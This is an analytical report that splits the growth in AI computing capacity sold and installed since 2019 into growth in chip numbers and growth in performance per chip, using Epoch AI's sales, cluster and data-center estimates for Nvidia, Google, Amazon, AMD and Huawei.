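Growth in actual sales can be divided between quantity and performance using estimates of how many chips each maker sold and how fast each model is. Epoch AI publishes both figures for every quarter but does not divide the growth. The divisions below are original calculations that apply the logarithmic rule to Epoch AI's table of January 28, 2026, which covers Nvidia from early 2022 to October 26, 2025. Epoch AI has since updated its database, including a large revision to its estimates for Amazon's chips that affects the combined totals for all makers.

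### Nvidia's third quarters

The third quarter of 2025 is the last complete one in the table. In that quarter Nvidia sold an estimated 541,067 B300s, 347,023 B200s, 126,826 H100s and H200s, and 17,168 H20s, or 1,032,084 chips in all. Adding up the same quarter in earlier years gives:

| Third quarter | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | Average per chip (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,306 | 73,961 | 0.33 |
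| 2023 | 399,719 | 342,678 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,065,786 | 832,382 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,084 | 2,373,178 | 2.30 |

Dividing each row by an earlier one gives the growth factors:

| Period | Chips | Performance per chip | Capacity | Share from number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.81× | 2.57× | 4.63× | 39% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.67× | 0.91× | 2.43× | 111% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0.97× | 2.94× | 2.85× | −3% |
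| 2022 to 2025 | 4.66× | 6.88× | 32.1× | 44% |

Over the three years, the logarithms of growth are 1.540 for the number of chips and 1.929 for performance per chip, which add up to 3.469 for capacity. The number of chips accounts for 1.540 ÷ 3.469, or 44%, of the growth. On average, Nvidia sold 1.67× as many chips each year as the year before, and the average chip was 1.90× as fast.

The last two years differ sharply from that average. The number of chips accounted for more than all of the growth between 2023 and 2024, and performance per chip accounted for more than all of it between 2024 and 2025.

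### Why the two causes take turns

Performance per chip jumps when one generation replaces another, and the number of chips grows in between. The replacements are quick. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia was earning much more from the H100 than from the A100 by January 2023, only a few months after the first H100 shipments. Once nearly everyone is buying the new generation, the average performance of chips sold hardly rises until the next one arrives.

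The number of chips stalls during a replacement because of prices. The spending figures in the table below are approximate because they are Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by the single typical price it lists for each model.

| Quarter | Spending (billions) | Average price | Chips | Average per chip (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | $2.7 | $12,400 | 221,000 | 0.33 |
| Q1 2023 | $2.7 | $17,700 | 152,000 | 0.60 |
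| Q3 2023 | $9.2 | $23,000 | 400,000 | 0.86 |
| Q3 2024 | $23.1 | $21,700 | 1,066,000 | 0.78 |
| Q3 2025 | $39.5 | $38,300 | 1,032,000 | 2.30 |

Between the third quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, spending hardly changed. Buyers got 31% fewer chips because H100s cost about twice as much as A100s, but they got 24% more capacity. From 2023 to 2024, the average price was nearly flat, so buyers spent 2.5× as much and got 2.7× as many chips. The following year, spending grew 1.7× and the average price grew 1.8×, so the number of chips fell slightly.

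These estimates are somewhat circular because Epoch AI calculates chip counts by dividing revenue by price. If it overestimates the price of a new generation, it will undercount chips in the quarters when that generation takes over.

The alternation also makes any multi-year result sensitive to where it starts and ends. The three years from 2022 to 2025 contain two replacements (Ampere by Hopper, then Hopper by Blackwell) but only one full year of growth in between. Shorter periods with one replacement and one expansion give the number of chips more weight:

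- From 2022 to 2024, capacity grew 11.3×, and the number of chips accounts for 65%.
- From 2023 to 2025, capacity grew 6.9×, and the number of chips accounts for 49%.

The starting point also explains why performance per chip grew 1.90× a year, faster than any long-run trend in chip design. In the third quarter of 2022, nearly every Nvidia chip sold was an A100, which had been on sale for two years. By the third quarter of 2025, most were Blackwells. A Blackwell is 8 times as fast as an A100 at 8 bits, but the two generations first shipped about four and a half years apart, so speed grew 1.59× a year between them. Performance per chip sold grew faster because sales shifted from A100s mostly to Blackwells in only three years.

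### All five makers

The January table also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It has data on all five makers only from 2024, so the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 are the only pair to compare.

| Maker | Chips, Q3 2024 | Chips, Q3 2025 | Growth in chips | Growth in performance per chip | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,065,786 | 1,032,084 | 0.97× | 2.94× | 2.85× |
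| Google | 558,676 | 780,745 | 1.40× | 3.12× | 4.36× |
| Amazon | 375,000 | 575,000 | 1.53× | 1.91× | 2.93× |
| AMD | 142,432 | 114,247 | 0.80× | 1.50× | 1.20× |
| Huawei | 112,500 | 200,000 | 1.78× | 1.65× | 2.93× |
| All five | 2,254,394 | 2,702,076 | 1.20× | 2.39× | 2.86× |

Total capacity rose from 1.36 million to 3.89 million H100e. An increase in the number of chips accounts for 17% of that growth, and higher performance per chip accounts for 83%. Every maker's average chip became faster. Google's improved the most because its TPU v6e has 4.7 times the 8-bit speed of the v5e it replaced.

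Nvidia and AMD both sold fewer chips, so the whole increase in the number of chips came from Google, Amazon and Huawei. The estimate of that increase is weak, because the Amazon and Huawei figures are among the least certain in the table. Epoch AI later cut its Trainium2 total by 44%. If that cut applied equally to every quarter, Amazon's chip sales, including its older models, would have been flat over the year at about 320,000 a quarter. For all five makers, the number of chips would then have grown 1.11× and performance per chip 2.52×, and the share of growth due to more chips would fall from 17% to 10%.

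### Better models and a changed mix

Some of the rise in average performance came from buyers moving between product lines rather than from new models within a line. Calculating this mix effect requires deciding what counts as a line. For Nvidia, a reasonable choice is a flagship line, in which the B200 and B300 succeed the H100 and H200, and a China line consisting of the H20.

The flagship line made up 74% of Nvidia's chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 98% a year later. At 2024 performance levels, that shift alone would have raised the average chip from 0.78 to 0.99 H100e, or 1.26×. Better chip models account for the remaining 2.33× rise, from 0.99 to 2.30 H100e. Calculating the effect of better models first gives similar results, with 2.27× from better models and 1.30× from the change in mix.

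On a logarithmic scale, using the first order, the number of chips accounts for −3% of Nvidia's growth in capacity over the year, the mix for 22% and better models for 81%. The last share would be a little higher if Nvidia had sold no Hopper chips that quarter, but one in eight of the flagship chips it sold was still an H100 or H200.

The mix effect is much smaller across all five makers. Counting each maker's chips as one line and the H20 as its own gives 1.04× to 1.07× for the mix and 2.23× to 2.30× for better models. The disappearance of the H20 raised the average, but Google and Amazon, whose chips are slower than Nvidia's flagships, grew from 41% to 50% of all chips sold, which nearly cancelled out the gain.

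### Three tests of the 2025 result

Nvidia's estimated sales of computing capacity nearly tripled in a year, even though it sold slightly fewer chips. This result depends on several choices and estimates that could reasonably have been different.

In the third quarter of 2024, the China-only H20 made up 26% of Nvidia's chips but only 5% of its capacity. Leaving it out turns a 3% fall in the number of chips into a 28% rise, and turns the dip in performance the year before into a rise of 1.17×. Also leaving out the A800 and H800, the earlier versions for China, makes that rise 1.14×.

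The count of Blackwell chips may also be wrong. Nvidia's totals through October 2025 were higher than Epoch AI's for Blackwell and lower for Hopper. Scaling Epoch AI's quarterly estimates to match Nvidia's totals gives 1.17× as many chips in 2025 as in 2024. This assumes the estimates were off by the same proportion in every quarter, which nobody outside Nvidia can check.

Counting dies instead of packages changes the answer most, because nearly every chip in the 2025 figure has two dies and none of the 2024 chips did. Nvidia's 1.03 million packages contained 1.92 million dies.

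| Version of the 2024 to 2025 comparison | Number | Performance of each | Capacity | Share from number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.97× | 2.94× | 2.85× | −3% |
| Scaled to Nvidia's own totals | 1.17× | 3.04× | 3.57× | 13% |
| Without the H20 | 1.28× | 2.34× | 3.00× | 23% |
| Counting dies | 1.80× | 1.58× | 2.85× | 56% |
| Counting dies, without the H20 | 2.40× | 1.25× | 3.00× | 80% |

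Either of two plausible corrections would reverse the claim that Nvidia sold fewer chips. The claim that performance per package caused most of the growth is much more robust, because it holds in every version that counts packages. The last row is the most relevant to how much silicon Nvidia used. It shows that flagship dies became only a quarter faster on average, while Nvidia sold 2.4 times as many of them.

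The three-year result depends less on whether the chips made for China are included. Leaving out the A800, H800 and H20 changes growth in the number of chips from 4.7× to 4.6× and growth in performance per chip from 6.9× to 7.0×, because the first and last quarters contain few or none of them. Counting dies instead of chips still changes the result, giving 8.7× as many dies, each 3.7× as fast, and raising the share of growth from quantity to 62%.

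### Nvidia's stock since 2022

Adding up the quarters gives the stock of Nvidia chips sold since the beginning of 2022, where the swings are smoother.

| Date | Chips (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100e) | Average per chip (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| End of 2023 | 2.06 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| End of 2024 | 5.90 | 4.69 | 0.80 |
| October 26, 2025 | 9.47 | 11.38 | 1.20 |

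| Period | Chips | Performance per chip | Capacity | Share from number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.68× | 1.89× | 5.07× | 61% |
| 2024 | 2.86× | 1.20× | 3.44× | 85% |
| January to October 2025 | 1.61× | 1.51× | 2.43× | 53% |

Both the number of chips and their average performance grew in every period. Even in 2024, when the average chip sold was barely faster than in 2023, the stock's average performance rose 20%. New chips raise that average if they are faster than the average chip already in the stock, and the stock at the end of 2023 still contained many A100s. Older chips also limit how quickly Blackwell chips raise the average. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 2.30 H100e, but the stock's average had reached only 1.20 by late October.

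The table begins in 2022, so this stock leaves out the V100s and A100s that Nvidia sold earlier. Omitting them exaggerates growth in 2023, when they would have added substantially to a small stock, but has little effect by 2025.

A later estimate, from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), extends the series to the end of 2025. It puts cumulative sales at 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, about 860,000 more Blackwells than the January table shows through October 26. Adding these, and ignoring the few Hoppers sold after that date, brings Nvidia's stock to about 10.3 million chips and 13.6 million H100e. Over 2025, the number of chips grew 1.75×, performance per chip 1.65× and capacity 2.9×, so the increase in the number of chips accounted for 53% of the growth in capacity. Some of the 860,000 may come from revisions to earlier quarters, but that wouldn't change the year's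 total.

The division changes again when only chips in operation are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were in operation by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. With a one-quarter delay, the Nvidia chips in operation at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September. There were 1.96× as many as a year earlier, and they were 1.58× as fast on average, so the number of chips accounts for 60% of the growth. A delay raises the share of growth that comes from the number of chips because the chips not yet in operation are the newest and fastest models.

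### Why estimates of total growth fell from 3.3× to 2.5×

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold each quarter. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth at about 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023. Over three years, quarterly sales would grow 36-fold at 3.3× a year but 16-fold at 2.5×.

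Most of the difference arises because the earlier fit included the 2023 surge. Growth usually alternates between chip numbers and performance, but in 2023 both grew at once. Nvidia sold 2.7× as many chips in the fourth quarter of 2023 as in the fourth quarter of 2022, and their average performance was 2.2× higher, so the total computing capacity sold rose 5.8×. Hopper was replacing Ampere just as demand took off after the release of ChatGPT.

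The January data already showed the slower rate. Fitting the same kind of line to the seven quarters from the start of 2024 to September 2025 gives growth of 2.7× a year, close to the later estimate.

Incomplete coverage adds to the apparent growth in the longer period. Epoch AI's table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so adding them looks like a jump in sales. They made up 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, according to the table, but Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because they accounted for less than 10% of chip production in early 2024. Refitting the trend to the table's quarters from 2022 through September 2025 gives growth of 3.9× a year for all makers and 3.5× for Nvidia and Google alone.

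Neither figure quite matches Epoch AI's 3.3×. Epoch AI's fit may have used a slightly different version of the data or included the last quarter of 2025, for which the table had only partial sales. Treating that quarter as complete lowers the figure for all makers from 3.9× to 3.4×.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because the surge of 2023 had left it small compared with annual sales. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock should slow toward the same rate. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, which would fit such a slowdown if the figure refers to the stock.

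Most growth since 2024 has come from faster chips rather than more chips, at least until the table ends. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the five makers' combined chip sales rose 1.55×, or 1.34× a year, and average performance rose 2.72×, or 1.95× a year. The number of chips accounts for 30% of the growth, or 26% after the same proportional cut to Trainium2. But this period includes the whole switch from Hopper to Blackwell and almost none of the expansion that followed.

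### The lull before Rubin

In the 2026 data, the number of chips should account for a larger share of growth. Nvidia's average performance per chip sold had reached 2.41 H100e by October 2025, and it would be 2.53 if Nvidia sold only Blackwell chips. Until Rubin arrived, Nvidia could therefore raise its average by at most 5%, and nearly all further growth had to come from selling more chips.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in additions slowed further after 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant. It suggests this may reflect a lull between chip generations. Earlier cycles make that plausible, because in a year without a new generation, growth has to come from more chips alone. If it is a lull, growth would recover with Rubin. But a lasting slowdown, in which makers also struggled to produce more chips, would look the same in the data up to July 2026.

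Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending in October 2026 included $20 billion from Rubin systems. The rest, about $88 billion, was 1.7 times its total data-center revenue a year earlier. If Blackwell prices and networking's share of revenue stayed the same, Nvidia would have sold roughly 1.8 million Blackwells, compared with 1.05 million chips in the same quarter of 2025. The Rubin revenue would add 290,000 to 400,000 chips, depending on their price.

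| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 (rough) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.05 million | 2.1–2.2 million | 2.0–2.1× |
| Average per chip (H100e) | 2.4 | 3.4–3.7 | 1.4–1.5× |
| Capacity (H100e) | 2.5 million | 7.1–8.1 million | 2.8–3.2× |

Under these assumptions, the number of chips accounts for about two-thirds of the growth, compared with almost none the year before. The assumptions are generous, because part of the revenue pays for networking equipment and processors. A 10% rise in Blackwell prices would also lower the total by more than 160,000 chips.

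Even at the lower figure for Rubin, its chips would have supplied 36% of the capacity while making up about a seventh of the chips. The average capacity per chip can change abruptly, because each further tenth of Nvidia's sales that moves from Blackwell to Rubin adds 0.63 H100e. As long as capacity is measured by 8-bit speed, faster chips will probably account for even more of the growth in the next replacement than they did in the last.

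### Google's TPUs in 2026

Google's chips went through a similar cycle on a different schedule. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU capacity in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the beginning of August, as in its second. A 65% rise in the number of chips accounted for 72% of that growth.

Compared with the year before, however, the growth came mostly from faster chips. The January table implies that Google received about 720,000 TPUs from May to July 2025, with a capacity of 680,000 H100e. In roughly the same months of 2026, it received 800,000 TPUs with a capacity of 2 million H100e. The number of chips grew 1.1× and their average performance 2.6×, so the increase in chip numbers accounts for about 10% of the year's growth in capacity received.

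Both answers are correct for their periods. Google received an estimated 781,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 but only 441,000 in the first quarter of 2026, as it moved from the v6e to the v7, which costs nearly three times as much. The 65% jump mostly restored the earlier number of chips, but with much faster models.

The latest figures may also include the first chips of the generation after the v7. The average TPU equaled about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than the v7's 2.33, so some of the chips were probably faster than a v7. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom started production shipments of Google's TPU 8i in that quarter. The average comes from rounded totals, so it is too imprecise to show how many of the new chips Google received.

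### The AI 2027 forecast in hindsight

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast the world's stock of AI computing capacity, measuring chip efficiency as performance per unit area of silicon. Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell dies are all about the same size, so counting dies is the fairest way to test the forecast.

| | Quantity | Performance of each | Total | Share from quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's forecast, per year | 1.65× | 1.35× | 2.25× | 63% |
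| Nvidia's stock in 2025, by die | 2.25× | 1.28× | 2.89× | 76% |
| Nvidia's stock in 2025, by package | 1.75× | 1.65× | 2.89× | 53% |

The forecast was close on efficiency but too low on the number of chips. In 2025, the number of Nvidia dies alone grew as much as total capacity had been forecast to grow. The same was probably true worldwide, since Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled that year and Nvidia supplied most of it.

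One year is a limited test of the forecast, which ran well beyond 2025 and gave an average yearly growth rate. Its split between more chips and faster chips could still look different by the end of the period. A Rubin die is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell die at 8 bits, so as Rubins accumulate in the stock, the efficiency figure may prove to be the one that was too low. At 16 bits the effect would be much smaller.

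## What observed clusters show since 2019

Estimates of Nvidia's sales by chip model begin in 2022, when the A100 was already nearly two years old. Evidence on the V100 comes from clusters, which are systems of many chips linked by a network. Owners of large clusters often announce which chips they installed, how many, and when the system opened. Known clusters contain only a small part of the world's chips, but they show what buyers were installing at a given time.

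### Nvidia's installed stock

In February 2025 Epoch AI used cluster announcements to estimate the combined speed of all Nvidia data-center chips in operation. For each quarter, it counted the chips of each model in newly opened clusters and multiplied the counts by estimated prices, which started at the launch price and fell 30% a year. It compared the total value with Nvidia's chip revenue three months earlier, which it assumed to be 80% of data-center revenue, and then scaled up every model's count by the same factor.

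Suppose the clusters that opened in one quarter contain 6,000 A100s at $11,000 each and 2,000 V100s at $7,000 each, worth $80 million in all. If Nvidia's chip revenue was $400 million, the method multiplies both counts by five, which gives 30,000 A100s and 10,000 V100s. The real factor is also about five, because known clusters account for roughly a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

Epoch AI multiplies the scaled counts by each chip's 16-bit speed and subtracts chips that have failed. It assumes chips last five years on average, but the evidence for this varies widely. The Titan supercomputer averaged one failure per GPU every 2.9 years, while failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s work out to one per GPU every nine years.

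By this method, Nvidia's installed stock grew 2.3× a year from 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2× to 2.5×. It reached about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equivalent to 4 million H100s. Epoch AI also tested how much the result depends on its assumptions:

| Change to the method | Growth per year | Final stock (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Prices fall 10% to 40% a year | 2.3–2.4× | 3–5 × 10²¹ |
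| Chips start work 1 or 6 months after sale | 2.3–2.4× | 3–5 × 10²¹ |
| Average lifespan of 3 or 9 years | 2.3× | 3 or 4 × 10²¹ |
| Largest cluster in each quarter left out | 2.4× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Data grouped by year | 2.1× | 4 × 10²¹ |

The growth rate is stable because an error that raises every year's total by the same proportion doesn't change it. The 90% interval understates the uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated it by repeatedly resampling the clusters at random, which accounts for chance in which clusters are known but not for a wrong price or a bias that all known clusters share. The tests also provide little evidence about the number of chips, because the published results include only total FLOP/s.

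### From FLOP/s to chips

Epoch AI's table lists the total FLOP/s of each chip generation in each quarter. Dividing that total by the speed of the generation's main chip gives an approximate number of chips. Pascal is the generation before Volta.

| Generation (main chip) | FLOP/s, end of 2019 | Chips | FLOP/s, end of 2024 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal (P100) | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 104,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 104,000 |
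| Volta (V100) | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 416,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 648,000 |
| Ampere (A100) | none | none | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,630,000 |
| Hopper (H100) | none | none | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 3,030,000 |
| Total | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 520,000 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 6,410,000 |

Over the five years, total capacity grew 72×. The number of chips grew 12.3×, or 1.65× a year, and average performance per chip grew 5.8×, or 1.42× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of chips accounts for 59% of the growth in capacity.

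Blackwell had not yet appeared in the cluster data, so counting dies instead of packages would give the same split. The measure of speed matters more. Rating each chip at its fastest 8-bit or 16-bit speed doubles the figures for the A100 and H100 but leaves the V100's unchanged. By that measure, capacity grew about 142×, and the increase in the number of chips accounts for 51% of the growth.

The conversion is approximate because the table rounds FLOP/s to two digits and each generation includes slower models than its main chip. Plug-in versions of the V100 and H100, for example, are slower than the versions assumed here, so the true number of chips could be somewhat higher. The clusters also contain almost no H20s, although Nvidia sold nearly a million of them in 2024, according to the sales estimates.

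The split depends on how the oldest chips are counted. Pascal made up 20% of the chips at the end of 2019 but supplied only 4% of capacity, which lowered the starting average speed. Leaving Pascal out at both dates raises the share of growth that comes from more chips to 63%. The table also shows the same Pascal capacity from late 2018 to the end of 2024, although most of those chips should have failed by then if their average lifespan was five years. Removing all Pascal and Volta chips from the 2024 total lowers the share to 56%.

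### Twice as many A100s as the sales estimates show

The revenue model behind the sales estimates partially checks the cluster estimate, and the two agree well on Hopper chips. The table below compares the number of Hopper chips in operation with the number sold at least three months earlier, excluding the H20.

| Date | In operation (cluster estimate) | Sold three months earlier (sales estimate) |
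|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 98,000 | 103,000 |
| December 2023 | 465,000 | 602,000 |
| June 2024 | 1,420,000 | 1,590,000 |
| December 2024 | 3,030,000 | 3,030,000 |

The cluster table and Epoch AI's sales estimates differ on the A100. In the cluster table, Ampere capacity rises from 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2021 to 8.8 × 10²⁰ in mid-2023, equivalent to 2.1 million more A100s. Estimated sales over the same period are only 0.91 million A100s and A800s. The sales table leaves out January 2022, but that month would add only about 75,000 chips. Accounting for the three-month delay, by shifting the period back three months and assuming that late 2021 sales matched those of early 2022, raises the total only to about 1.1 million.

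Prices are the most likely cause of the discrepancy. The sales table implies that buyers spent $10.9 billion on these A100s and A800s at about $12,000 each. The same money would buy 2.1 million chips only at about $5,200 each. The cluster method produces prices in that range because it lowers them by 30% every year after launch. Starting from $12,000 in mid-2020, an A100 would cost $5,900 by mid-2022 and $4,100 by mid-2023. Applying these falling prices to the sales table's quarterly A100 spending gives about 2.0 million chips, which accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy.

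The launch price is an assumption, and a higher price would leave part of the gap unexplained. At $15,000, the same calculation gives 1.6 million chips.

The sales table's steadier price is more plausible. Epoch AI based the 30% decline on anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years. Some of those prices may have come from resellers, but the calculation should use the price Nvidia received. In its later work on chip spending, Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a decline of only 7% a year.

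Price can't be the full explanation, though. The same 30% rule should also have inflated the count of H100s by late 2024, but the Hopper counts match almost exactly. Another error may have offset the overcount.

One possible explanation is how clusters are dated. Pilz and colleagues, who describe the dataset that Epoch AI used, usually date a cluster from the first report that it exists, which can come weeks or months after it opens. Revenue from new chips can therefore be assigned to the previous generation. The cluster table adds no A100s in the third quarter of 2020, just after Nvidia began shipping them, and still adds them in the spring of 2024, after they disappear from the sales table.

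The assumption about networking revenue has a smaller effect. Epoch AI believes that chips made up 70% to 90% of Nvidia's data-center revenue throughout the period. If the true share was 70%, assuming 80% would overstate the number of chips by 14%.

Other public evidence does not settle which count is right. Pilz and colleagues suggest, based on limited reports, that Nvidia made 1.5 to 3 million A100s by the end of 2024. Both counts fall within that range. The cluster table peaks at about 2.9 million, while adding sales estimates from 2022 onward to the table's 0.7 million A100s at the end of 2021 gives about 1.7 million.

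The discrepancy has little effect on the five-year split. The table compares the original result with two corrections. One removes 1.2 million A100s from the 2024 stock. The other uses the cluster table only up to the end of 2021 and adds the sales estimates after that, without subtracting failed chips.

| Version, end of 2019 to end of 2024 | Chips | Performance per chip | Capacity | Share from number of chips |
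|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster table | 12.3× | 5.8× | 72× | 59% |
| 1.2 million fewer A100s | 10.0× | 6.5× | 65× | 55% |
| Sales estimates from 2022 on | 14.6× | 6.3× | 92× | 59% |

The discrepancy matters much more for individual years. In the cluster table, capacity grew only 1.7× in 2023, the slowest rate of the five years, even though Nvidia's sales surged. The table credits so many A100s to 2022 that the stock looks too big at the start of 2023. The version with sales estimates gives 2.8× for 2023, which fits the surge much better. The sales table gives 5.1×, but it omits chips sold before 2022.

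### The leading AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, uses the same dataset to study the largest systems. It covers more than 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the fastest system at the time. Its growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

| Systems and measure | Chips per year | Performance per chip per year | Total per year | Share from number of chips |
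|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.60× | 2.54× | 50% |
| All leading systems, 8-bit, from July 2021 | 1.69× | 1.54× | 2.60× | 55% |
| All leading systems, fastest format | 1.46× | 1.77× | 2.55× | 40% |
| Company-owned systems, 16-bit | 1.82× | 1.50× | 2.69× | 60% |

At 16-bit precision, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for growth are 1.5× to 1.8× for the number of chips and 1.5× to 1.7× for performance per chip. The intervals overlap, so the data can't show which grew faster.

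Individual systems give a similar split. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. The number of chips had grown 7.2× and the speed of each 7.9×, so the number of chips accounts for 49% of the 57-fold growth. (A footnote in the paper puts Summit's speed ten times too high, which would make the growth less than sixfold.)

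The largest systems are an imperfect guide to the world's stock of AI chips. Their owners usually buy the latest chips, while the stock includes older ones and cheaper models. Performance per chip grew 1.60× a year in the leading systems but only 1.42× in Nvidia's installed stock. Pilz and colleagues similarly compare the leading systems with AI chips in general, whose 16-bit speed improved 1.38× a year.

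Ownership also changed. Many leading systems in 2019 were government supercomputers that already had tens of thousands of chips, so the trend in the number of chips started from a high level. The number of chips in leading public systems then grew only 1.11× a year, while performance per chip, measured in each chip's fastest format, grew 1.75×. Company-owned systems are probably a better guide to the total stock, because companies bought most of the chips and because adding chips accounts for 60% of the growth in these systems' computing capacity, close to the 59% for the stock.

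Companies can also add chips by building more sites without enlarging the biggest one. The largest system's share of the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips fell from about 13% in early 2019 (Summit) to about 5% in early 2025 (Colossus), so the total grew faster than the largest system did.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. Coverage ranges from less than 4% of Google's TPUs to 20% to 37% of H100s, and from none of Apple's chips to about 43% of Meta's. A missing Google system could easily have ranked in the top ten. Uneven coverage probably does not explain the surplus of A100s in the stock estimate, because the dataset seems to cover a smaller fraction of A100s than of H100s, which would normally make the estimated number of A100s too low.

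### The largest single site in 2026

The record for computing capacity at one site has grown quickly since Colossus opened. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers in H100e:

| Date | Largest site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
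| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3× a year since August 2024 by fitting a trend to only ten observations. When it randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within plausible limits, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. This range includes the 2.5× a year that Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems since 2019, so the apparent acceleration could be due to chance over a short period. The record has grown more slowly over the longer run, at about 2.1× a year from Summit, worth about 3,500 H100e at 16 bits, to Prometheus.

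Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI site, to take the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100e, and the site probably reached about that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's working IT power in November at about 946 megawatts, compared with 824 megawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI had expected Abilene to have 1.0 million H100e by then. If Abilene does, and the two sites get similar performance per watt, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million.

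The split between more chips and faster chips varies greatly between record-holders. If Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e with Blackwell chips worth 2.5 H100e each, it has about 440,000 of them. That is 2.2 times as many chips as Colossus 1 had in February 2025, so the number of chips accounts for 46% of the 5.5-fold growth in capacity. If all the chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site in December 2025 were Trainium2s, worth about 0.67 H100e each, it had some 700,000. The number of chips then accounts for almost 150% of its growth over Colossus 1, because each chip was slower than those in Colossus 1.

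For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then assumes that the site uses its owner's usual chips. It does not observe the number of chips at these sites. Colossus 1 and 2 are among the few sites with disclosed chip models and counts. The site data are therefore better evidence of total capacity than of how that capacity divides between more chips and faster chips.

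The chips in a large data center may not all work together as one computer. Pilz and colleagues try to count only systems on a single campus that work as one, while Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and are usually within 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them. The 2026 record may therefore overstate the size of the largest system available for a single training run.

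Coverage has improved since the earlier dataset. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Even the largest sites are small compared with the world total. Prometheus's 760,000 H100e in May equalled about 4% of the capacity that all makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the size of the largest site could barely change for a year while the world's capacity keeps growing.

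## Why computing capacity grows faster than data-center power

Nvidia sold slightly fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but together the newer batch needed almost twice as much electricity and could do nearly three times as much arithmetic. Newer chips are faster partly because they draw more power and partly because they do more arithmetic with each watt. Only the extra power adds to a data center's electrical load, so computing capacity grows faster than power whenever chips become more efficient.

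### Watts per chip and operations per watt

Performance per chip is the product of two things, so the identity for capacity can have three factors:

capacity = number of chips × watts per chip × operations per second per watt

Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one uses gives their total power. Efficiency is computing capacity per watt, so dividing growth in capacity by growth in total power gives growth in efficiency. If efficiency rises 1.4×, a company can expand its capacity 2.8× while only doubling its chips' power.

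Epoch AI's sales table of January 2026 lists a thermal design power (TDP) for almost every chip model, so all three factors can be calculated. The chips that the five makers sold in the third quarter of 2024 had a combined TDP of 1,064 megawatts, and those sold in the same quarter of 2025 had a combined TDP of 2,116 megawatts.

| Maker | Number of chips | Watts per chip | Efficiency | Capacity | Chip power |
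|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.97× | 1.98× | 1.49× | 2.85× | 1.91× |
| Google | 1.40× | 1.28× | 2.44× | 4.36× | 1.79× |
| AMD | 0.80× | 1.27× | 1.18× | 1.20× | 1.02× |
| Huawei | 1.78× | 1.44× | 1.14× | 2.93× | 2.56× |
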